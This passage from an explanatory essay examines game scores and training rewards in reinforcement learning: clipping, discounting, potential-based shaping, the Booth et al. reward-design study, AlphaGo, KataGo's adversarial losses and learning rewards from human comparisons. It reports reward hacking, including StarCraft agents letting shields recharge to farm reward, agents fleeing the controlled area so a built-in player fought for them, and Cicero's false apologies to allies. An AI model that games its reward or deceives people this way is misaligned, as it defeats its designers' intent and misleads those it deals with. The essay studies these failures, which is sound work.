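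*PRO-LONG* (2026) also uses BALROG's measure. It lets an agent play up to five games in succession and reports the best result so far, averaged over repeated runs. This suits a study of whether agents learn from earlier attempts, but failed games don't lower the score, so a reckless dive that kills the hero in four games and succeeds in one counts as a success.

Some developers now count ascensions directly. In 2020 Küttler and colleagues thought machine learning would not win the game in the foreseeable future. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended as a dwarven Valkyrie after 37,140 turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that this was its third attempt and, as far as Kenny could determine, the first recorded ascension by an agent built on a language model. One ascension falls well short of Küttler and colleagues' standard for solving the game, which is ten in a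 row with randomly assigned heroes. Valkyries are also among the easier roles.

In November, the software-testing company Antithesis reported a much faster method. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the company's system finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80 percent of seeds, the numbers that fix the game's random events. This figure measures the share of dungeons a search can solve, not how often an agent wins when it has one life and cannot go back.

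Even a count of ascensions leaves out how the agent won. Ryan and colleagues recall a program called SWAGGINZZZ, which ascended in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers and manipulating them without using any turns. It achieved NetHack's official aim, but the developers soon removed the trick.

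## What researchers change before training on a score

The boat circled and the NetHack teams camped because the score rewarded something other than what people wanted. But agents seldom train on the score exactly as the game awards it. A program first has to read the score from the game, researchers usually rescale it, and they often add other rewards. Any of these steps can change which policy earns the most reward, so an agent's odd behaviour may come from the training reward even when the score rewards what people want.

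### Reading the score

Software can read an Atari game's score from the game's memory. This method failed for the Flash games in OpenAI's Universe because each game stored its score differently. Many of them showed the score on the screen, but ordinary text-recognition software struggled with unusual fonts, moving backgrounds and objects that passed in front of the digits. OpenAI therefore built a reader from a convolutional neural network, which is suited to images, and sent the agent whatever score the network read. Of the 1,000 Flash games in the first release, 100 had reward functions.

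The agent therefore received its reward through a learned model, although researchers would still have called the result a score. The network's task was much easier than a learned reward model's, since it copied a number that already existed and anyone could check its output against the screen. It could still misread the score. Suppose the reward at each step is the change in the score, and the network reads 1,200 as 7,200 for one frame. The agent receives 6,000 points it did not earn, then loses them when the network next reads the score correctly. The error almost disappears from the return, unless the episode ends on the misread frame.

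Clark and Amodei explain that the boat in CoastRunners can keep earning points by circling because the targets reappear. That is enough to account for its behaviour without misread digits, and no published account attributes the behaviour to them.

### Clipping

Atari games have very different score ranges. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. A neural network learns by comparing its prediction with what happened and adjusting itself in proportion to the error. Larger rewards produce larger errors and larger adjustments, so a learning rate that suits one game can ruin training on another.

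*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the agent known as DQN, dealt with differences in score scale between games by changing every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. Rewards of 0 stayed as they were. Later work usually describes this step, called clipping, as limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores change by whole numbers. With clipping, one learning rate worked for all seven games in the experiments. However, the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one, as the paper notes.

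Clipping can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the Parcel Street courier has time to deliver either the urgent parcel or two ordinary ones. The urgent parcel earns 30 points, and the two ordinary ones earn 20 in total. After clipping, the urgent parcel earns 1 and the ordinary ones earn 2 in total, so an agent that learns perfectly from the clipped rewards will deliver the ordinary parcels.

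*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it gets a reward instead of how much it gets in total. This does no harm in Pong, because every reward is already 1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, yet the agent trained on clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets. A version trained on unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

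Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues write in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) that clipping rewards can prevent an agent from learning the best policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues still accept clipping as a good rule of thumb for Atari games, where an agent that collects rewards more often usually raises its score.

### Discounting

Researchers normally report an agent's undiscounted score, but most agents learn to maximise a discounted one. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that these are different objectives and asks researchers to state the discount factors they use for training and for evaluation.

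The difference can be large. An Atari game runs at 60 frames per second and an agent usually acts on every fourth frame, which makes 15 decisions per second. Suppose one policy takes 100 points immediately, while another gives them up and collects 1,000 points 20 seconds later, or 300 decisions away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward counts for

1,000 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 49 points,

so the agent prefers the 100 points, although the second policy gets ten times the score. With a discount factor of 0.997, which Schaul and colleagues used for their basic agent, the later reward counts for about 406 points and waiting wins.

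Researchers also choose when an episode ends. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some training software ends the episode when one is lost. Castro found that this setting can greatly affect performance. Among widely used libraries, it is on by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3 and off in Dopamine and Gymnasium. When it is on, rewards after a death don't count toward the agent's total for that episode. The agent would then have no reason to get the bird in Road Runner killed in order to replay the first level, even though the game's scoring is unchanged.

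### What newer Atari agents do instead

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. It keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the values the network has to predict, and rescales those values to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer of the network so that its predictions, converted back into points, stay the same. The agent can then learn from the full score. Across 95 percent of games, the typical size of the network's updates varied by a factor of less than 100 with Pop-Art, compared with almost 10,000 under clipping and more than a million with neither method.

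The effect on scores was mixed. Across 57 games, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32. It did much better on Centipede and Gopher, and substantially worse on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, learning from the real score led to a lower score. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and in the long run this safer approach scored more. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which kept both agents from considering anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead, a problem that clipping had partly hidden.

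They call the unclipped rewards "the true rewards", using the phrase for the standard against which something else is compared. Here, the game's score is compared with a clipped copy of itself, not with a learned reward model.

A different method keeps the rewards whole and compresses the network's estimates of future reward. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the formula for this squashing function:

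h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small positive number. If the last term is ignored, 100 becomes about 9 and 10,000 becomes about 99, so the larger value still comes out ahead. By 2021 this had become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Agent57, then the leading Atari agent, used it.

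Squashing can still change which of two policies ranks higher when outcomes are random. An even chance of 225 points or nothing is worth 112.5 points on average, more than a certain 100. But squashing turns 225 into about 14 and 100 into about 9, so the gamble's average squashed value is only about 7. An agent that learns average squashed values will therefore take the certain 100.

Schaul and colleagues also tried training one network on ten objectives at once. Five used the clipped reward and five the unclipped reward, each with a different discount factor between 0 and 1. In each episode, a selection rule picked the objective whose policy seemed most likely to get a high raw score. Because the rule selects by raw score, the agent can use a distorted reward for as long as it helps raise that score.

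Researchers still clip rewards. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) includes clipping in the standard preparation of Atari games, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) keeps only the sign of each reward for training. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on clipped rewards and reports the raw score. A reader who sees only the table of scores in such a paper could easily assume that the agent learned from those scores.

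### Shaping rewards and the bicycle

Clipping and discounting change rewards that the game already gives. When a game gives too few rewards, as NetHack would if it rewarded only ascension, researchers often add shaping rewards for intermediate steps.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning rewards as it approached the goal and losing nothing as it rode away.

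Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a row of positions that ends at a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for every move, and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. The agent can then step forward and back forever, gaining 1 point per round trip. Subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal fixes this.

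| Move | Cost of moving | One-sided bonus | Two-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the goal | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| One step back | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Total for both moves, including the cost | | +1 | −2 |

With the two-sided bonus, going forward and back costs exactly what it cost before the designer added anything.

### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state of the game a number, Φ, called its potential. A state with a higher potential should be one from which the agent can expect to do better. When an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

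F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent trains on the original reward plus F.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards over three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂
= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]
= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In this telescoping sum, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the first and last potentials remain, regardless of the episode's length or the route between them.

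With γ = 1, the total is Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the agent ends where it began, s₃ and s₀ are the same state, so the total is zero. Course slides from Brown University (2024) explain the intuition behind the whole method as a requirement that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop sum to zero. The bicycle's one-sided reward did not meet this requirement.

With γ below 1, a single loop can earn or lose a little, but the last term shrinks towards 0 as the episode continues. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in the same place. Adding the same amount to every policy's return cannot change which one is best, so a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that potentials are the only form of shaping that guarantees this when the designer knows nothing about the game's rules or its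 original reward.

For the undiscounted case, Klassen assumes that every episode ends in a final state that the agent can't leave, and gives that state a potential of 0. If a time limit cuts the episode off and the last state keeps its own potential, an agent can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several standard algorithms, an agent that receives this shaping learns exactly as it would without it if its initial estimates of future reward included the potentials. The designer's hint affects how quickly the agent learns, and further experience can override it.

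The theorem guarantees that this kind of shaping preserves the best policies for the original reward, whether or not that reward is any good. Suppose OpenAI had added a shaping reward to the CoastRunners score, based on a potential that measured progress around the course and was set to 0 at the end of every episode. If circling was the best policy for the score alone, it would still be the best policy with shaping. To make racing the best policy instead, OpenAI would have needed a change to the reward that the theorem doesn't cover.

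*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most successful work on robots has used simpler shaping rewards than potential-based ones, without the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Adjusting a potential-based reward can also remove this guarantee. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses potentials to reward language-model agents for intermediate progress, but limits any single loss to 0.3. An agent that breaks a completed step can therefore earn back more than it lost by repairing the damage in several smaller steps. In one such case, it ends where it started with a net gain of 0.3. The limit affected between 0.4 and 5.2 percent of the agents' turns, so the paper doesn't claim that the best policy stays the same.

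### Recharging shields and moving water

Dharna and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of two added rewards that agents learned to exploit. The first comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each soldier or vehicle on one side. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. But the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, have shields that recharge. The agents learned to stop attacking a Protoss unit they could have destroyed, let its shield recover, and then damage it again.

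If a unit has 50 points of shield, the agents can gain another 50 points of reward each time it recharges, but destroying the unit ends that reward. A potential equal to minus the enemy's remaining health and shields would have removed this incentive, because the agents would have lost 50 points during each recharge. The designers patched the exploit, but Dharna and colleagues do not describe how.

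In early experiments without the shaping reward, agents still found a loophole. They ran outside the area where the learning system controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought competently on their behalf. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the games. They fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary, without changing the reward.

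Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, where a player may take tens of thousands of actions before winning a first badge. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. A program stored shrunken copies of earlier screens and gave a reward whenever the current one differed from all of them by more than a set threshold. This got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stopped at a spot in the first town with moving water, flowers and people walking about. The animations kept combining into new pictures, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying there than by walking to the next town.

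Whidden raised the threshold so small animations no longer counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The fix worked because he could see what was keeping the agent from exploring. Dharna and colleagues expect this to become harder in more complicated settings.

In both cases the fault lay in rewards that researchers had added, unlike in CoastRunners, where the points came with the game.

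### How experts design rewards

Experiments suggest that these slips are ordinary. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design reward functions. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, though most were students, including 17 doctoral students and 7 advanced undergraduates.

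The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent had 200 steps and was supposed to be fed for as many as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They received $40, with another $10 for the ten best agents.

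A reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is fed and 0 otherwise was correct and available from the start, and all the algorithms provided could learn from it. But 97 percent of participants added shaping, and they tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were close together, 83 percent of the rewards worked, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners.

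One participant's choice shows what went wrong:

| State of the agent | Reward that states the task | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever, although they look sensible as a ranking of how pleasant each state is. If the food is six steps away and thirst returns after ten, a trip earns 6 × 0.3 on the way, 4 × 1 while the agent eats, and 6 × −1 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of −0.2. Spending the same 16 steps at the water earns nearly 3, even with brief spells of thirst, but the agent never eats.

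Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants judged how good each state was by itself. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. The bicycle's designers made a similar mistake when they rewarded each good move without adding up the rewards over a whole circle.

Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the results. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). With one reward function, agents were fed for an average of 5,000 to 20,000 of their 400,000 training steps at 0.99,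 and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

These results come from one toy problem and a one-hour session, so the percentages may not carry over to professional projects. An engineer with weeks to work on the problem would probably notice an agent that never eats. But real tasks are harder to describe than this one and seldom come with a correct reward to compare against.

Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define two rewards, one to state the task and one to tune so that the agent learns better. The tuned reward can take any form, because practitioners can use the other to check whether the agent did the task. This depends on the first reward capturing the task, which it did for Booth and colleagues because they had defined the task themselves.

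## When the score is the goal

People who call a game's score the true reward can claim in two situations that it captures the whole task, as the correct reward did in Booth and colleagues' experiment. The first is when researchers use a game to compare learning algorithms, because they ask the agents only for a high score. The second is in chess or Go, where the rules define winning, so there is no further purpose behind the result. The claim is much stronger for chess and Go.

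### The benchmark defence

The Arcade Learning Environment turns Atari games into reinforcement-learning problems, usually by rewarding the agent with the change in score from one frame to the next. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built it to evaluate general agents, which can learn many tasks without special preparation for each. They wanted games that were varied, interesting enough to represent problems people might face in practice, and made by an independent party to avoid experimenter bias. They tuned their agents on five games, then tested them on 50 others chosen at random.

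Researchers have good reason to leave a game's scoring alone, since it is independent of them. If they rewrote it whenever an agent did something odd, they might unintentionally favour one algorithm.

Krakovna and colleagues don't mind loopholes in an Atari benchmark. They distinguish designing learning algorithms from designing rewards. An algorithm designer wants agents that achieve whatever objective they are given, while a reward designer wants the objective to match the intended outcome, so a loophole that pleases the algorithm designer can be a failure for the reward designer. If one algorithm finds a loophole worth 5,000 points and another plays as the game's makers expected and gets 3,000, the algorithm designer would judge the first to be better, because score is the only thing the benchmark measures.

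This defence holds as long as people use the score only to judge how well an agent can maximise it. But Bellemare and colleagues were interested in general competence, and a score is only evidence of that. In Tennis, an agent has to do something fairly elaborate to win its first point, but it can avoid losing points by doing very little. In their learning experiments, a policy that took no action at all got the best score in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, and a top score earned that way shows little about whether an algorithm can learn. They also let researchers limit the length of an episode, partly because a "degenerate agent" could make a game of Tennis last forever by refusing to serve.

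OpenAI's CoastRunners benchmark similarly failed to measure racing ability, because its score would have ranked a circling boat above every boat that finished. The result was good evidence that the algorithm could learn to score points, but not that the agent could race.

Better algorithms make this problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. If every agent tested had been too weak to find the lagoon, the CoastRunners scores might have tracked racing skill quite well, and the benchmark would have seemed sound until a stronger agent found it.

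### Games whose rules define winning

Winning at chess means doing what the rules call winning. Checkmate has no further purpose behind it, so a player who delivers it has won in the sense that matters. The points in CoastRunners, however, did not express the purpose of a boat race.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from a reward of this kind. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, gave it 1 at the end of a game it won, −1 at the end of a game it lost, and 0 for every earlier move. They had first trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts, with 57 percent accuracy. They then trained a copy of this network further through reinforcement learning, by having it play against earlier versions of itself. This adjusted the copy towards what they call "the correct goal of winning games", for which predicting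 expert moves had been a proxy. The copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original.

In Go, the designer's wish, the written rule and the training reward nearly match, whereas in Parcel Street all three differed. The wish is to win under the rules, a program can apply those rules exactly, and rewards of 1 and −1 need no clipping. Designers can also do without shaping rewards, because when a Go program plays against itself, one side normally wins, so nearly every game gives it something to learn from. Ascending in NetHack is just as clear a goal as winning at Go, but almost every game of NetHack ends before the player ascends.

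### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on move 37, placing a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, as saying that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching from DeepMind's London office, told the researchers that the colleague narrating the game paused, and that the room spent the next hour or two unsure how it would unfold. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of what Go players know.

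Whether a strategy is ingenuity or reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted, not on how surprising it is. Move 37 looked as wrong at the time as a boat going in circles, but AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the move helped it win. OpenAI wanted the boat's score only as a measure of racing, so a high score did not justify circling.

Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the robot arm that flipped its Lego block at the other. They admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Each agent found an unusual way to do well on its given objective, and neither the behaviour nor the reward shows which solution the designers would welcome. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the designers wanted, and the designers may never have considered the case.

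Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before they move, is an example from the middle of the spectrum. Meta built a program called Cicero to play it and designed the program's messages to match its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero would stop writing to a player it was about to betray. After a move that an ally would dislike, Cicero often apologised for not seeing the ally's message in time, and the ally often forgave it.

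Diplomacy's rules allow all of this. Zijlstra says that even the honesty had a strategic purpose, since players stop trusting someone who lies too often. The false excuse was skilful play if the designers wanted only a program that wins at Diplomacy, but it exploited a loophole if they also wanted an honest negotiator.

### Winning by half a point

People can want more than a win, even in Go. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the program always tries to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin of victory.

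With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a program that wins with probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Suppose it is ahead and can choose between two moves:

| Move (invented numbers) | Chance of winning | Margin if it wins | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 0.5 points | 0.98 |
| Ambitious | 96% | 20 points | 0.92 |

The program plays the safe move, giving up 19.5 points to raise its chance of winning by 3 percentage points. When every sensible move is almost certain to win, its goal provides no basis for choosing between them, so it may give up points without improving its chance of winning.

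Rewarding the margin itself would create a worse problem. Suppose a risky plan wins by 60 points 30 percent of the time and loses by 5 points otherwise. Its average margin is 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 5 = 14.5 points. A program that maximised the margin would choose this plan over a guaranteed half-point win, and would lose seven games out of ten.

KataGo, a free Go program by David Wu, combines the two. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the quantity it maximises as

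sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final margin in points and b is the width of the board, which is 19 at full size. The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x₀ is the margin KataGo predicts when it starts considering a move, and c sets how much the margin matters. Wu started with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

Suppose c is 0.4 and KataGo predicts that it will win by 10 points. Letting the lead shrink to half a point would lower its utility by about 0.12, so it has a reason to keep those points. Winning by 20 points would add about 0.12, but winning by 50 would add only about 0.29, because the arctangent curve flattens. The margin term always stays between −0.4 and 0.4, while winning instead of losing adds 2, so a certain win of any size beats a certain loss. KataGo may still accept a slightly lower chance of winning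 in return for more points, since a gain of 0.12 offsets a drop of about 6 percentage points in that chance.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player gets a head start. AlphaGo only had to win against Ke Jie, but a student who wants to know which moves lose points learns little from a program that treats a half-point win and a 30-point win alike. In a mailing-list announcement of *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu also reported that giving the score significant weight seemed to help training, contrary to experience with earlier programs.

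### The early pass

A Go player wins by holding more of the board than the opponent, so someone has to decide who holds what at the end. The game stops when both players pass in succession. People then usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them from capture, and remove those stones before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

Programs need a rule that works without this discussion. The University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* notes that Go programmers often use a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules. *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) sets out these rules in ten short statements. Each player scores a point for every stone of theirs on the board and for every empty intersection that connects only to their own stones. The core rules leave dead stones on the board, though an optional amendment lets players agree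 to remove them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary took a corner of the board, let KataGo surround the rest, and scattered weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended.

The two ways of counting can produce opposite winners, as in this example. The adversary plays Black and has 15 stones around a corner with 30 empty points, plus 30 dead stones elsewhere. KataGo plays White and has 44 stones. The other 242 points are empty and connect to stones of both colours. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

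| How the game is counted (invented position) | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players remove the dead stones first | 15 + 30 = 45 | 44 + 242 + 30 + 6.5 = 322.5 | White |
| Dead stones stay on the board | 15 + 30 + 30 = 75 | 44 + 6.5 = 50.5 | Black |

The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Yet the adversary plays Go very poorly. *Human games*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, shows Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beating the adversary twice by more than 250 points.

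### Was it a real win?

In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, several Go players objected that human players would have removed the dead stones and declared KataGo the winner. One argued that KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the game people care about instead of exploiting a technical rule. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* partly agrees, saying KataGo was "in a way" right to expect a win, since it could easily have captured most of the stones.

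The evidence is against another claim some critics made, that KataGo lost under rules it wasn't trained on. Wu trained KataGo on a range of rules, including Tromp–Taylor modified so that dead stones don't count if the stones around them are "pass-alive", meaning that the opponent could not capture them even with unlimited moves in a row. Wang and colleagues used the same modified rules, but in the games they published, the surrounding KataGo stones were not yet pass-alive, so the dead stones counted. They had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass sooner against people. One critic on LessWrong checked the definition of pass-alive and withdrew the objection.

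With even a little search, KataGo usually checks what will happen if its opponent also passes, and plays on. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary won 88 percent of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15 percent if it didn't. KataGo's code therefore applied the rule correctly, but its neural network misevaluated an unusual kind of position. Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20 percent of the training data used the modified Tromp–Taylor rules, so it may have included few positions like these.

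The adversary's win was valid under the rules in force, and it exposed a flaw in KataGo's network. It is not evidence that the adversary plays better Go than KataGo, and Wang and colleagues stress that the adversary loses even to amateurs. The remaining dispute is about which rules count as Go. Bill Taylor, who wrote the background notes to *The game of Go*, argues that the core rules are the "real" ones because they are all a computer needs, and that the rest are for the convenience of human players. Most of the objectors would say that the convention about dead stones is part of the game.

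The two sides would nearly always agree on the winner, because a careful player captures any stones that could affect the count before passing. A program can also follow rules closer to human practice. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* (2021) describes a version based on Japanese scoring. It adds two phases after the passes so that players can capture dead stones without losing points. These rules are far longer than Tromp and Taylor's, and they still differ from the Japanese rules in a few rare positions.

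Wang and colleagues then closed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. But a new adversary, trained against the repaired KataGo, learned to win without the early pass. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It also won 97.3 percent of games against the original KataGo, at a search setting where the researchers judge KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The objection about dead stones doesn't apply to these wins, because KataGo actually loses the stones.

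### A test for any score

To test whether a score is the true reward, we can ask whether the designer would accept every behaviour that achieves it. Almost every score passes if the designer considers only the behaviour they had in mind, so the test has to include the strangest ways of achieving the score. It also has to specify what the score is for.

| Number | What it is for | Behaviour to consider | Acceptable? |
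|---|---|---|---|
| Atari score | Comparing how well algorithms maximise reward | Exploiting a loophole | Yes |
| Atari score | Finding out whether an agent can play Tennis | Refusing to serve | No |
| Result of a Go game | Winning a match | Winning by half a point | Yes |
| Result of a Go game | Teaching a student | Giving away points when ahead | No |
| Result under Tromp–Taylor rules | Finding flaws in KataGo | Winning through an early pass | Yes |
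| Result under Tromp–Taylor rules | Finding the better Go player | Winning through an early pass | No |

If the designer would accept every behaviour that the score rewards, the score is the true reward in both senses, because it is the standard for judging performance and it captures what the designer wants. One unacceptable behaviour is enough to show that it isn't. Concluding that it is the true reward is less certain, because people can consider only the behaviours they have thought of. For example, professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had beaten it with an early pass or a captured ring before their adversaries did.

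## Game agents trained on learned rewards instead of the score

People can often recognise an agent's strange behaviour when they see it, even if they could not have predicted it, and learned reward models rely on this ability. Researchers have compared agents trained on learned rewards with agents trained on scores in the same games.

### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person watches two clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one in which better things happen. The person can also call a tie or answer "can't tell", and the program discards any pair marked "can't tell". The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to rate each one consistently.

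For Atari games, the reward model is a neural network that takes in the four most recent frames and outputs a predicted reward for that step. Adding up the predictions over a clip gives a total, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns these totals into the probability that the person will prefer the first clip:

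P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the person's answers. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer:

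| Person's answer | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the first clip | −ln 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Prefers the second clip | −ln 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Calls a tie | Average of the two | 0.81 |

If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is large, and training adjusts the network to predict more reward for clips like the second and less for clips like the first.

People sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer is random. This changes the prediction from P to 0.9P + 0.05. A mistake on a pair whose totals differ by 10 then produces a loss of about 3 instead of 10, so it has less influence on the network.

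Training the agent and training the reward model happen at the same time:

1. The agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the person's answers, and the updated model supplies the agent's rewards from then on.

People answered most queries in three to five seconds, and their answers covered less than 1 percent of the agent's play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run cost about $25.

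### Seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. They blacked out the on-screen score because the network might otherwise have learned to read it. The judges were contractors who played each game for five minutes before judging it and received a short guide to good and bad play.

The researchers compared these agents with two other kinds. One trained directly on the score, with the usual reward clipping. The other learned from comparisons made by a program that always preferred the clip with more points. The results from this second kind show how well the method works when the judge agrees with the score and makes no mistakes.

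The agents trained on human comparisons improved substantially on most games. They usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of program-made comparisons, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. An agent trained on program-made comparisons eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the score, so a reward model could learn the game. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people found short clips of Q*bert confusing.

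In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human judgements did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm, A3C. An agent that starts with random moves seldom passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, so their preferences worked like a shaping reward.

The advantage in Enduro seems to have come from the human judges, because the program's comparisons were also hard to learn from in that game. A different algorithm, DQN, achieved comparable results by training on the score, so the advantage doesn't show that the score was unusable. The result also comes from a single run, as do all the results with human judges in these seven games.

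### Keeping level with other cars

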